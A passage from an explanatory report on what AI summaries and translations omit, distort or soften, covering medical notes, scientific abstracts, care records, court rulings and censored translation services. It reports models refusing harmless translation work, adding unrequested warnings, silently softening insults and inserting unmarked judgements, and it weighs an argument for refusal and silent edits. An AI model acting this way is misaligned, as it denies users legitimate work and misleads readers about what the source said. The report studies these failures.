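A perfect omission detector would still miss content that is present but inadequate. In *Beyond Omission* (November 2026), Roy compared answers to the same 157 practical questions in English, Bengali and a mixture of the two. The answers came from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B. Before running the models, Roy listed the points each answer had to contain and marked those critical for safety or for the task.

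The rate of critical omissions differed by only 0.3 percentage points between Bengali and English, which could easily be chance. But the Bengali answers scored 5 points lower on how fully they met the critical requirements, and the share that met every requirement was 9 points lower. The whole deficit came from the two open-weight models. GPT-6.1 Sol did no worse in Bengali, but it was also the only one of the three models that reasoned before answering.

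One question was what to do when files suddenly have unfamiliar extensions and won't open. Qwen's English answer was to disconnect the computer from the internet and leave the files alone. Its Bengali answer left out the disconnection, and its advice about the files was to remove any virus and restore the system to an earlier date, which could destroy evidence. An omission count would catch only the first fault. The two open-weight models failed to meet 58 more critical points in full in Bengali than in English, and only eight of those were outright omissions.

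GPT-5.4 scored the answers, and its agreement with a native speaker on the Bengali ones was slightly below the level Roy had set in advance. But a human reviewer agreed with it in 79 of 81 cases on whether a critical point was missing altogether. Roy studied answers to questions rather than translations, but the same problem arises in translation. A count of omissions in the witness statement would not include "a horrible woman", because the English does contain an insult.

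## What disappears from AI summaries

To count the omissions in a summary, researchers must decide what it should have included, and they have used quite different standards for this.

Suppose an AI system reduces the Portuguese witness statement to one sentence: "A woman says that her neighbour, who had no knife, insulted her on the stairs." The witness said only that he did not have the knife in his hand at that moment, so the summary leaves out a qualification in her claim. An assessor can see this by comparing the two texts, without having to judge what the police need.

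The summary also leaves out the brother. Whether that is a fault depends on how important he is, and only someone who knows police work can judge that. But if the system mentioned the brother when a man made the same statement, it would be treating equal cases differently. An assessor could show this by comparing the two summaries, even without knowing what a good summary should contain.

### Claims that lose their limits

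Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for lost limits in summaries of science. Ten LLMs summarised 200 abstracts from leading scientific and medical journals, and three of them also summarised 100 full medical articles, which made 4,900 summaries in all. The researchers did not ask whether the original conclusions were justified. They asked only whether the summary claimed more than the original did, and they classed a text as "generalised" if its conclusions had any of these features:

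- **No quantity:** the text states a result about a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective", without saying how many people it applies to. Linguists call such statements generics.
- **Present tense:** the text says that a treatment works, where a narrower claim would be that it worked in the people studied.
- **Recommendation:** the text advises a course of action.

One of the originals reported a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people with type 2 diabetes. It concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. The summary by Meta's Llama 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in this group. It omitted the doses, the placebo comparison, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index. A doctor who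 read only the summary would have no reason to suspect that these limits existed. The original conclusion does not mention safety, so the model either added that claim or took it from elsewhere in the abstract.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were already generalised. The table gives the number of generalised summaries of these abstracts, first after a simple request for a summary and then after one that also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

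| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |

Asking for accuracy made generalised summaries more likely for every model that received both requests except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. Another possibility is that the request produced longer summaries with more conclusions, any one of which could make the whole summary count as generalised. The odds of a generalised summary were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, but most people who use a chatbot cannot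 change this setting.

Peters and Chin-Yee report that Llama 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely to be generalised than the abstracts, but that figure is an odds ratio, which can make the effect seem larger than it is. In the table, the number of generalised texts rises from 20 to 89, about four and a half times as many.

The coding is also strict enough to count a change of tense as an overgeneralisation. One abstract said that weight-loss surgery "was associated with" less cancer among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek wrote "is associated with", keeping both the patient group and the comparison with no surgery. This counts the same as the dulaglutide summary, though it would mislead few readers. The older models turned a description into advice in at most 5% of summaries. The table therefore shows how often models broadened a claim in some way, and the share of seriously misleading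 summaries must be lower.

Human summarisers also broaden claims, but those in this study did so less than the models. For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee collected the summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the expert summaries. The comparison is demanding because *Journal Watch* authors are specialists writing for other specialists. A university press office might have done no better than the models.

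Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* gives two possible explanations for why models overgeneralise. They may learn to do it from their training texts, since scientists often overgeneralise too. Or the people who rate answers during training may prefer ones that sound helpful and widely applicable. The second explanation fits the poor results of several newer models, but it does not explain why the Claude models, which were also trained this way, stayed closest to the originals.

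All these models are well out of date, and nobody seems to have published the same test on 2026 models. The nearest thing to a follow-up is *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026). They asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate how widely 18 research conclusions, in varying wordings, applied on a five-point scale. Compared with laypeople, psychologists rated the generic versions as narrower by about 0.3 points and biomedical researchers by about 0.5. ChatGPT-5 rated them as broader than laypeople did by about 0.25 points, and DeepSeek by about 0.5.

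The researchers also asked which wording would best report a typical finding. Only 6% of the human participants chose the bare generic ("XYZ is an effective treatment"), compared with 52% of ChatGPT-5's answers. DeepSeek mostly chose "This study suggests", as the people did. ChatGPT-5's preference suggests that the habit persisted, but choosing a wording in a survey is a different task from summarising a paper.

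A scientist who reads "statins reduce the risk" may fill in some of the limits the summary left out. Laypeople are less likely to do this or to look up the original.

### The same notes for a man and a woman

Some English councils now use LLMs to summarise social workers' case notes on the older people they support. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care*, tested whether a person's gender affects the content of such summaries. He took a London council's records of 617 people and had Llama 3 produce a version of each with the gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith is an 87 year old, white British woman" became "Mr Smith", with the same age and needs. He left out notes that would make little sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and discarded any pair whose sentences no longer matched in length.

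Four models then summarised both versions at six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. The models were Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, both from 2024, and BART and T5, which dated from 2019 and served as a benchmark.

Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure. Gemma showed the largest. It used words for physical health 15,065 times in the men's summaries and 14,391 times in the women's, and words for mental health 3,623 and 3,351 times. It described men as "unable" to do something 373 times and women 276 times. These examples come from its paired summaries:

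| In the man's summary | In the woman's summary |
|---|---|
| Treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 after a fall | Had "subsequent health complications" after a fall |
| Referred after a serious fall and a fractured bone in his neck | Has a "current situation" and "healthcare needs" |
| Is unable to access the community | Manages her daily activities despite poor mobility and memory |
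| Has a complex medical history | Lives alone in a town house |

Everything in the right-hand column could be true. A manager who read only the woman's summary would at worst find it vague, and even one who compared it with her notes might consider the choice of detail reasonable. The bias becomes visible only when someone changes nothing but the gender and finds that the choice of detail changes too. The method needs many pairs because Gemma ran at its normal temperature, so even two summaries of the same text would have differed somewhat. Only a consistent difference across thousands of summaries points to gender.

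Rickman also checked whether Gemma had invented illnesses for the men. He searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a term had no basis in the notes, 11 of them about women. The gap therefore came mainly from omissions in the women's summaries. Part of the reason may be that Gemma often opened women's summaries with phrases like "The text describes", which take up room that a diagnosis could have filled when length is limited. The word "text" appeared 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men.

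The average difference is slight. For physical health words, it is about one extra word for men in every five or six pairs. The examples in the table are much starker because Rickman chose them to illustrate the pattern.

The study cannot show that any woman received less care. No social worker read the summaries or used them to make decisions, and someone would normally visit the person before deciding how much help to provide. Rickman argues that first impressions could still affect how quickly a case gets attention, and that a visit would not entirely undo them. That is plausible, but testing it would mean giving social workers the paired summaries and comparing their decisions. Both models were also small, with seven and eight billion parameters, and the notes were at most 500 words long.

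Equal treatment is an incomplete standard, because a model that left dementia out of every summary, for men and women alike, would pass Rickman's test.

### What matters in a clinical note

Summarisers have to judge which details matter, especially in medicine. In an example from Reiter, a patient tells the doctor that he feels hot all the time. The summary has to include this because leaving it out could lead to a wrong diagnosis, but it can safely drop what the patient said about parking.

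For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of consultations, most of them mock appointments with a family doctor. Two doctors checked each note against its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior doctor settled their disagreements. A sentence in the transcript counted as omitted only if it was clinically relevant and missing from the note. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

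| | Invented content | Omitted content |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors as a share of all errors | 44% | 17% |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Omissions were nine times as common as inventions when counted per note. The percentages in the second row differ by a factor of only a little over two because they have different denominators. Asgari and colleagues conclude that inventions are more likely to lead to harm, because an invention was more likely than an omission to be major. That is right for a single error, but there were so many more omissions that the major ones outnumbered the major inventions by more than three to one. A hospital that checked its notes only for invented content would therefore miss most of the major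 errors.

These averages cover 18 different set-ups, some far worse than others. Major omissions in 25 notes fell from 61 to none over four successive versions of one prompt. The later versions required the model to include every important negative finding (such as "no fever"), to record whether the patient had drug allergies and to preserve quantities. The original prompt already included a warning that leaving fields out might harm the patient. This may help to explain why asking for accuracy failed in Peters and Chin-Yee's test, since a general demand for care, unlike a list of required items, doesn't specify what has to stay.

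The result of zero deserves some caution because the team refined its prompts by repeatedly testing them on the same small set of consultations, and everyone on the team worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes such notes. More structure did not always help. When the model had to extract a list of facts first and then write the note from it, there were 47 major omissions, compared with 24 for an ordinary structured prompt.

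Doctors' notes are not a perfect benchmark either, because clinicians on the team who wrote notes from the transcripts omitted less than the model but invented slightly more. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), reviewers of summaries from 100 emergency visits found both omissions and inventions but judged that the average error had little potential for harm. A review of 30 studies of medical summaries found only one that analysed the risk to patients, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a proposed checklist for reporting such studies. Reported rates of invented content range from 1.47% (Asgari and colleagues) to 61.6%, so quoting a typical rate is of little use.

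Having doctors read every sentence is too expensive for routine use. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher and colleagues, 2024) replaces part of their judgement with a calculation. A program splits the conversation into separate facts, finds the ones missing from the summary and measures how much each matters to a simulated list of possible diagnoses. On this measure, "feels hot all the time" should score high and the parking nothing. The results broadly agreed with clinicians' views. But a fact can matter without affecting the diagnosis. For example, it would be dangerous to leave out a patient's refusal of a blood transfusion.

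Other researchers are trying to detect omissions with less computation. EmbedKDECheck, a detector for medical summaries, compares the source and summary using small word-embedding models, so a hospital could run it without an LLM. In a passage Reiter quotes, its developers complained that existing datasets mostly cover invented content, and they built a French dataset of omissions to test the detector.

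More commonly, a second LLM reads the transcript and the note and reports any problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight versions of this approach on pairs of notes that differed only in a planted error. The judges gave the faulty note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. LLMs showed a similar weakness when Fu and colleagues removed lines from poems. A multi-step checking procedure did better. A doctor sided with it on all ten notes where it disagreed with the best single judge, though the sample is small and the doctor was one of the researchers.

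### Can the reader go back to the source?

Leaving details out of a summary is generally reasonable, because the reader asked for something short and can open the original if the details matter. Someone deciding which of 40 papers to read needs a rough idea of each and would not want every dose and confidence interval.

It works less well for the omissions that Peters and Chin-Yee counted. "Reduced" is as short as "reduces", so keeping the past tense adds no length. The *Journal Watch* summaries condensed whole articles without significantly broadening the conclusions, and Claude 2's summaries did the same with the medical abstracts. A broadened claim also gives readers no reason to open the original, and those who think the summary is clear will probably stop there. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* quotes Peters as saying that a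 generalisation can seem harmless or even helpful until one realises that it has changed the meaning.

In health and social care, records can span decades, and staff often read a summary instead of the full notes because they do not have time to read both. Rickman expects summaries to be most useful to managers and social workers who do not know the case, but these readers are also the least able to notice when something is missing.

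Omissions can also be a problem when emergency doctors pass a patient to a colleague at the end of a shift. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), reviewers gave AI handoff notes an average of 4.00 out of 5 for completeness, against 4.16 for doctors' notes. However, 8% of the completeness ratings for the AI notes were as low as 2, compared with 2% for the doctors' notes. The average scores for patient safety were further apart, at 4.06 for the AI notes and 4.50 for the doctors' notes. The doctor taking over could check the full record, but would need to suspect that something was missing.

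When AI writes a note of a medical appointment, there may be no source to check it against. Unless the clinic keeps a recording, the only other record is what the doctor and patient remember. The doctor can correct the note that day if she notices the gap, but a colleague who reads it a year later cannot. Other people treat the note as the full account. A commenter on Reiter's post points out that many health systems assume that anything undocumented did not happen, so an omission can cause a hospital to lose payment for work it did or weaken its position in a malpractice case.

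A blank in such a note is ambiguous. A missing allergy entry could mean that the patient has no allergies, that nobody asked, or that the patient mentioned penicillin and the model left it out. Asgari and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by prompting the model to write "[NOT MENTIONED]" in any field that the conversation had not covered, so a later reader knows to ask about allergies. But the label is only as reliable as the model's reading of the transcript, and writing "[NOT MENTIONED]" when the patient did mention penicillin is worse than leaving the field blank.

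## Refusals, warnings and softening of sensitive content

When a user asks a model to translate a threat or summarise a rape trial, any harmful content is already in the source. Safety training can still affect the response, because developers train models to react to violent, sexual and abusive language, which looks much the same whether the user wants the model to invent it or translate it.

### How safety training reaches a translation

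Developers commonly train a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains why this can make the model refuse harmless requests too. Each training step that makes the model more likely to refuse one harmful request also makes it more likely to refuse any other request it processes in a similar way. The researchers found that, throughout training, the model processed harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming in very similar ways. A question about how to kill weeds could be one of these harmless requests.

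Innocent wording can also set off a refusal. A model trained to refuse "a detailed plan to rob a bank" may learn to refuse partly because of the words "a detailed plan". *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the openly harmful words from training examples and found that, in the models' representations, the harmless requests they refused were closer to the remaining text than the ones they accepted. Even so, *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers still have a limited understanding of why models refuse harmless requests after training on correctly labelled examples.

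The Portuguese witness statement is a harder case, because the abuse in it is real. Only the instruction to translate makes the request harmless, and safety training may include few examples of this kind. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) checked 500 samples from a large public collection of human ratings used in safety training and found nothing resembling a translation request. A model trained on such data might refuse to translate the statement because it resembles a harmful request, or might translate anything because its training never covered when to refuse a translation. Training on translation seems to reduce refusals. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a safety-tuned model refused to translate some abusive posts, and a version with further training on translation refused less often.

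These studies are about refusals. Softening more likely comes from training on human ratings, because a model that learns to avoid slurs may keep avoiding them even when it should be reporting someone else's words.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose the police officer asks for a translation of the statement and the neighbour's insult triggers one of these habits. She could receive any of the following:

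| Outcome | What the officer receives | Can she notice it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A message that the system cannot translate this text | Yes |
| Added warning | The full translation, with a note that it contains abusive language | Yes |
| Unmarked comment | "He called me a filthy whore, which is never acceptable" | Not from the English alone |
| Softening | "He called me a horrible woman" | Not from the English alone |

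The unmarked comment leaves the insult in place but makes the witness appear to say something she didn't. This does little harm here, but in a political speech or a suspect's interview, an added judgement could reverse the reader's impression of the speaker.

A model that adds a warning may also add comments without marking them as its own. Wuhrmann and colleagues reproduce a summary that Google's Gemma 4 wrote of a Swiss ruling on child abuse. The summary ends with an obvious note about the disturbing subject, but it opens by saying that the passage describes "a horrific act", which a reader could easily take for the court's own description.

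### What five models did with Swiss criminal rulings

The most detailed counts of refusals and warnings come from a benchmark that Wuhrmann and colleagues built in June 2026. They started with more than 15,000 criminal rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and kept long paragraphs that contained at least one word from a list of obscene, sexual and violent terms. Three LLMs then compared the 648 resulting extracts in pairs to rank them by severity, and the researchers kept the top 100. Of these, 89 dealt with sexual content or minors and 11 with physical violence. Selecting passages by severity was sensible, because choosing passages that a model had already refused would have made the test unfairly hard for similar models.

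The extracts were originally in German or French. The researchers used xAI's Grok 4.3 to translate them, so that each existed in German, French, Italian and English. They chose Grok because most mainstream models refused to translate some of the material. They made 5,200 prompts from the resulting 400 texts, each asking for a translation or a summary. The instruction was in the language of either the source or the output. Five models that an institution can run on its own computers answered every prompt three times, and three other LLMs judged the answers by majority vote.

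| Model | Summaries refused | Translations refused | Summaries with a warning | Translations with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (Meta) | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus (Swiss public institutions) | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |

Gemma and Qwen3 refused almost equally often, but Gemma also attached a warning to more than a quarter of its translations, a difference that a count of refusals alone would miss. Wuhrmann and colleagues object to the warnings partly because court staff may see them as attempts to influence their judgment of a case.

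These percentages come from some of the worst material the court handles, and the researchers warn against treating them as failure rates for everyday work. In the full set of 648 extracts, summary requests rarely led to refusals or warnings outside the 100 most severe extracts.

The output language made a large difference. The next table covers translations only.

| | Into German | Into French | Into Italian | Into English |
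|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusals | 1.9% | 13.6% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-OSS, refusals | 6.6% | 8.2% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama, warnings | 11.7% | 8.7% | 4.5% | 12.8% |
| Apertus, warnings | 3.9% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 20.4% |
| Gemma, warnings | 21.4% | 23.4% | 20.2% | 41.2% |

Llama refused to translate into French about seven times as often as into German. All three models that added warnings did so most often in English and least often in Italian. Wuhrmann and colleagues think that developers apply safety training unevenly across languages. That is plausible, but they did not examine the training data, and machine translation may have made some versions of an extract sound harsher than others. Whatever the cause, an institution that tests a model only in English could badly misjudge how it will behave in French.

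The language of the instruction had a more consistent effect. Llama and GPT-OSS both refused more often when the instruction was in the language of the source, which multiplied the odds of refusal by about 1.6 for Llama and 2.6 for GPT-OSS. If the refusal rate would otherwise be 5%, it would rise to about 8% and 12%. A clerk who wants a German ruling in French is therefore more likely to be refused if the instruction is in German than if it is in French. This comparison is more reliable than the one between output languages, because the extract stays the same. The effect favours readers who can't read the source, since they will normally write the instruction in their own language.

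Chance also affected whether a prompt led to a refusal or warning, and the researchers attribute 27% of the variation to it. Across the five models, 81.1% of the prompts led to no refusals or warnings in three attempts, 8.2% led to one, 4.7% to two and 6.0% to three. A clerk who meets a refusal may therefore get a translation by asking again. Testing each prompt only once would have produced a refusal or warning about 12% of the time, whereas 19% of the prompts led to at least one over three attempts.

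### Why the benchmark has no reliable figure for softening

For each response, the judges recorded whether the model refused, whether it added a warning, whether it passed judgement on the acts or people described, and whether it "sanitised" the text by omitting or blurring explicit details. These correspond closely to the four outcomes in the officer's case, but Wuhrmann and colleagues based their results only on refusals and warnings, which readers can see for themselves.

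They gave up on sanitising because the judges agreed so little, which they measured with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *P*<sub>o</sub> is how often the judges agreed and *P*<sub>e</sub> is how often they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was about 0.98 for refusals and between 0.74 and 0.80 for warnings. For sanitising it was 0.40 on summaries and 0.05 on translations.

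The disagreement over summaries is understandable. A summary of a violent assault has to leave out some of the violence, and judges can reasonably differ over whether a missing detail reflects squeamishness or ordinary shortening. A translation is supposed to keep every detail, so ordinary shortening can't justify an omission.

Kappa for translations may be low partly because the judges flagged very few of them as sanitised. If each judge flagged a random 1% of translations, any two judges would agree about 98% of the time, nearly always because neither had flagged the translation, but kappa would still be 0. Softening may have been uncommon, but the small number of flags can't establish that, because judges who are bad at recognising softening would also flag very little.

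The set-up also made subtle changes easy to miss. The judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each response, so they could not see a softened phrase near the end of a long translation. They deducted marks for softening when they scored overall quality from 1 to 5, but their scores did not agree closely enough to reliably reveal one weakened verb, even though such a change can make a serious offence in a criminal ruling look like a lesser one.

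### Softening that human raters could see

Ferrara and colleagues were able to measure softening because they used human raters. Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics rated 1,250 of the original sentences and one GPT-4o-mini paraphrase of each, with two raters per sentence.

Only 15.6% of the taboo sentences stayed taboo when paraphrased, and 51.6% fell two levels to informal. Of the derogatory sentences, 58.9% became informal or polite. Polite sentences mostly stayed polite. Some downward movement is inevitable because a sentence at the top of the scale can't go any higher. But rater inconsistency alone would have made about as many sentences ruder as milder, and a statistical test firmly ruled out such an even split.

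One of the originals greets someone with a homophobic slur and then asks a crudely worded question about the risk of HIV. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it three times and dropped the slur each time, twice replacing it with "individual". Two of the paraphrases also made the question more clinical. All three keep the health question, so they would serve a reader who wanted only that, but they remove the evidence a moderator would need to investigate a complaint about abuse.

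Softening could be a good deal less common in translation than in the paraphrases Ferrara and colleagues studied. Someone who paraphrases is supposed to change the words, and few slurs have an equally offensive synonym, so a human might have softened some of these sentences too. The study had no human paraphrases for comparison. A translator is under less pressure to soften, because most languages have plenty of insults to choose from.

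GPT-4o-mini rarely refused, so a provider that monitored only refusals would have seen almost no sign of the problem and thought the model nearly perfect at this task.

Automatic ratings were not much better. Ferrara and colleagues also had six small open models classify the sentences. For taboo originals, the average drop ranged from 0.6 to 2.3 steps depending on the model, compared with 1.7 in the linguists' ratings. Three of the models often put the original and the paraphrase in the same category, which would hide the softening. Larger models may do better, but the judges in the Swiss benchmark were newer and had trouble with the same question, so for now a credible estimate of softening needs human readers.

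### Blank translations that depended on the target language

*MultiSlav* tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 in March 2024 on 997 sentences in each of 20 translation directions between English, Czech, Polish, Slovak and Slovene. GPT-3.5 left 0.55% of the translations blank, and PaLM-2 left 0.12%. Google Translate skipped none of the controversial sentences, and its average quality score was almost the same as PaLM-2's.

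At least two things could explain why the sentence about the exploding apartment came out in Polish but not in Czech. A filter that checks the finished translation might react to the Czech wording and not to the Polish. The difference might also have been chance, as it often was with the Swiss rulings, and the researchers do not mention repeating the request. Either way, a news agency that sent the report to both countries could have mentioned the explosion only in the Polish version.

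Both models are long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems, but they do show why an average quality score is a poor check. A few blanks among nearly 20,000 translations barely affect the average, even if they all fall on the sentences about killings and explosives.

### Reports from news monitoring

The GDELT Project, which monitors online news in 65 languages, reported several of these problems in two blog posts by Kalev Leetaru. The posts are undated, but their position on the blog suggests September 2023. The first, *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"*, describes models that refused to translate mainstream news articles because the stories conflicted with the values of the models' developers.

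The same post describes changes of tone. Models replaced "Bidenomics" with "President Biden's economic policies", which could make an attack on Biden sound neutral. They also rewrote Kremlin statements to praise Ukraine's government and condemn Putin. In some translations, models added comments without marking them. In the post's example, a Russian statement says that troops will stay in Ukraine until they have removed all the Nazis, and the English translation adds that this is a false justification for the invasion. The added comment is accurate, but an analyst could mistake it for an extraordinary admission by the Russian government.

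A day later, the GDELT Project's *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation* added that refusals were far more common for news about Islam and other non-Western religions, indigenous peoples, women, LGBTQ+ people and discrimination. If a program skips the refused articles, such stories will be scarce in the news its users receive, and those users won't see that any were refused.

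These posts are useful observations from people who were translating news on a large scale, but they are weak evidence. They include no counts and do not identify the models or prompts behind the examples. The Russian example is phrased as something a model "might" write, so it may be an illustration and not a real translation. Older translation systems also dropped text, even if not because of its subject, so the posts are too generous in calling them neutral and transparent.

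GDELT blames the values of Western companies, but any institution that controls a model can use the same techniques, including a government that requires censorship. Sharkey (2025), in *Translation and Ideology in the Age of AI*, argues that translations by ChatGPT and DeepSeek are ideological in many of the same ways as human ones, because real interests and restrictions shape the models too. On that view, no translation system is entirely neutral, although some changes are far easier to detect than others.

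### The case for refusing harmful text

Wuhrmann and colleagues treat refusal as a failure, but Chu and colleagues, writing in March 2026, argue that a model fails when it faithfully translates harmful text, even if the request was innocent. They note that the code of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters requires translators to turn down material that could harm the public. They also cite the conviction of a man named Mehanna for supporting al-Qaeda, in a case that involved translating extremist books and videos. They think a model should refuse such work, or stop as soon as it reaches the harmful part.

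To test this, they used a model without safeguards to write 1,357 harmful texts in ten categories, including hate, self-harm and violence. They then asked nine models to do nine ordinary tasks with each text, and used OpenAI's moderation program to classify each response as harmful or not. Models completed translation more often than any other task, producing harmful output for 51% of the texts on average, compared with 40% for summaries. Across all nine tasks, the rate of harmful output was 4% for Llama 3, 36% for GPT-5.2, 39% for Gemini 3 Pro and 44% for Qwen3.

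Qwen3 therefore had one of the worst results here, although it looked perfect in the Swiss test. Llama 3 had the best result, while a later Llama refused and added warnings in the Swiss test. The comparison is inexact because the versions differ, but it shows how much a model's rating depends on what the text is for.

Chu and colleagues have a point about some texts, such as working instructions for a weapon, because translating them gives new readers an ability they lacked. A witness statement or a court ruling describes harm that has already happened, and translating it may help the victim. But Chu and colleagues' categories do not separate these two kinds of text well. A Swiss ruling on an assault could easily fall under graphic violence, the category in which the models complied most often.

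A human translator can ask who the client is and what the translation is for, but a model usually has only the text and whatever the user says about it. Stating an official purpose may not prevent refusals. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), small models of the kind institutions run themselves refused more questions when the prompt invoked legal authority, though the study did not cover translation.

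Even where the argument of Chu and colleagues succeeds, it supports only open refusal. Translators who follow the professional code they cite turn the job down rather than hand over a text with the worst parts missing, so the client knows that there is no translation. But the test would count a translation softened enough to escape the moderation program as harmless, just like a refusal. A developer who trained a model to do well on such a test could therefore end up rewarding silent edits.

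A refusal keeps harmful material from spreading at least as well as a softened translation does, and it doesn't mislead the reader. The best argument for a silent edit is that someone who wants weapon instructions may look elsewhere after a refusal, but may not notice that a translation lacks a crucial step. That might justify deception in a few extreme cases, but it would not justify changing an insult in a police statement. Readers with legitimate work would also have reason to distrust any system known to make silent edits, since they could not tell which translations it had changed.

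A model that stops partway through a document should also flag that it has done so. If it reaches a paragraph it isn't allowed to translate on page 12 of a 40-page file and stops there without notice, the reader may think the document ends on page 12.

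## Audits of translation services in use

In laboratory tests, researchers choose the model, the prompt and the settings. Users of a commercial translation service control few of these, and the company may have added its own filters. Auditors therefore test the service as the public gets it, by sending it text and examining the translations.

Ruo, Knockel and Reichert of the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates internet censorship, audited five translation services available in China for *Lost in Translation* (2024). Four were from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Youdao, and the fifth was Microsoft's Bing. They found that all five had rules that automatically removed part or all of a translation, more than 10,000 in total, and that only Alibaba gave users any notice.

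### Finding hidden rules from outside

Chinese platforms generally automate censorship with keyword lists, according to ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship*. The software acts on any text that contains a listed keyword, regardless of meaning, so a rule against a politician's name catches praise as well as criticism. Some rules require several keywords in the same text. A rule that combined a city's name with "protest" would not catch a travel guide that mentions only the city.

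The companies keep their lists secret, so a tester has to work backwards from a text that comes back incomplete. Deleting one character at a time from a 1,000-character article could take hundreds of requests, so it is much faster to halve the text. The tester sends only the first 500 characters. If the service still cuts something, those characters contain a complete trigger, which may be one keyword or a combination, and the tester tries the first 250. If not, the tester tries the first 750. After about ten requests, the tester knows where the trigger ends, and about ten more, shortening the text from the front, show where it begins. This isolates a single keyword, but if the rule has several, the tester also has to remove the harmless text between them. In 2019, Knockel and Ruohan Xiong published an efficient method for finding such combinations.

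A tester can find a rule only by sending a text that triggers it. *Missing Links* (2023), an earlier Citizen Lab study of search platforms in China, tested people's names, content already known to be sensitive and a continuing supply of news articles. Even a collection this broad will miss some rules.

A count of rules can also be too high. Lantern, which publishes findings extracted from censorship research, gives the total for the translation study as 11,634, with 9,414 found on Youdao. Some of Youdao's apparent rules were sequences that nobody would write by hand, including one that repeated the Chinese character for "snail" six times. The researchers suspected that Youdao used a machine-learning classifier as well as keywords. If so, some of these apparent rules are only text that the classifier happened to reject. The total is a poor measure of how strict the services are in general,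 since about four-fifths of it comes from Youdao.

### What the services removed

When a text triggered a rule, the services typically left out the line or sentence that triggered it, or the entire translation. Knockel told Rest of World, a technology news site, that if two sentences in a five-paragraph text mentioned China's president, Xi Jinping, Bing's Chinese competitors would delete those two sentences and translate the rest, whereas Bing always returned a blank.

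Tencent is a partial exception. According to Lantern, it removed the whole translation instead of one sentence when the text contained any of 15 ways of writing Xi's name, including "xijinping" and the nickname "xidada".

Bing's response withholds more, but users can at least see that something went wrong, as they can with a refusal, though they may blame their internet connection. Alibaba showed the error message "Query csi check not pass". Users can tell from this that the text failed some kind of check, but not which passage caused the failure.

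The services also differed in which text they checked. Lantern reports that Alibaba and Bing checked only the source, Baidu and Tencent applied the same rules to the source and the translation, and Youdao applied different rules to each. Most of the rules were in Chinese, so a person in China who used Bing to read an English news article in Chinese would encounter less censorship than someone who used Baidu, even though Bing reacted more severely to a trigger.

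In *Missing Links*, Citizen Lab found a similar difference between the companies' search engines. Baidu had more rules than Bing, but Bing's political rules were broader and affected more search results. Asked about the search findings, a Microsoft spokesperson told Fox News that the company had not yet fully analysed them and was contacting the researchers for more information. A year later, Chiu (2024) reported in *Microsoft Bing’s censorship in China is even “more extreme” than Chinese companies’* that Microsoft had maintained its heavy censorship in China despite growing scrutiny from American lawmakers.

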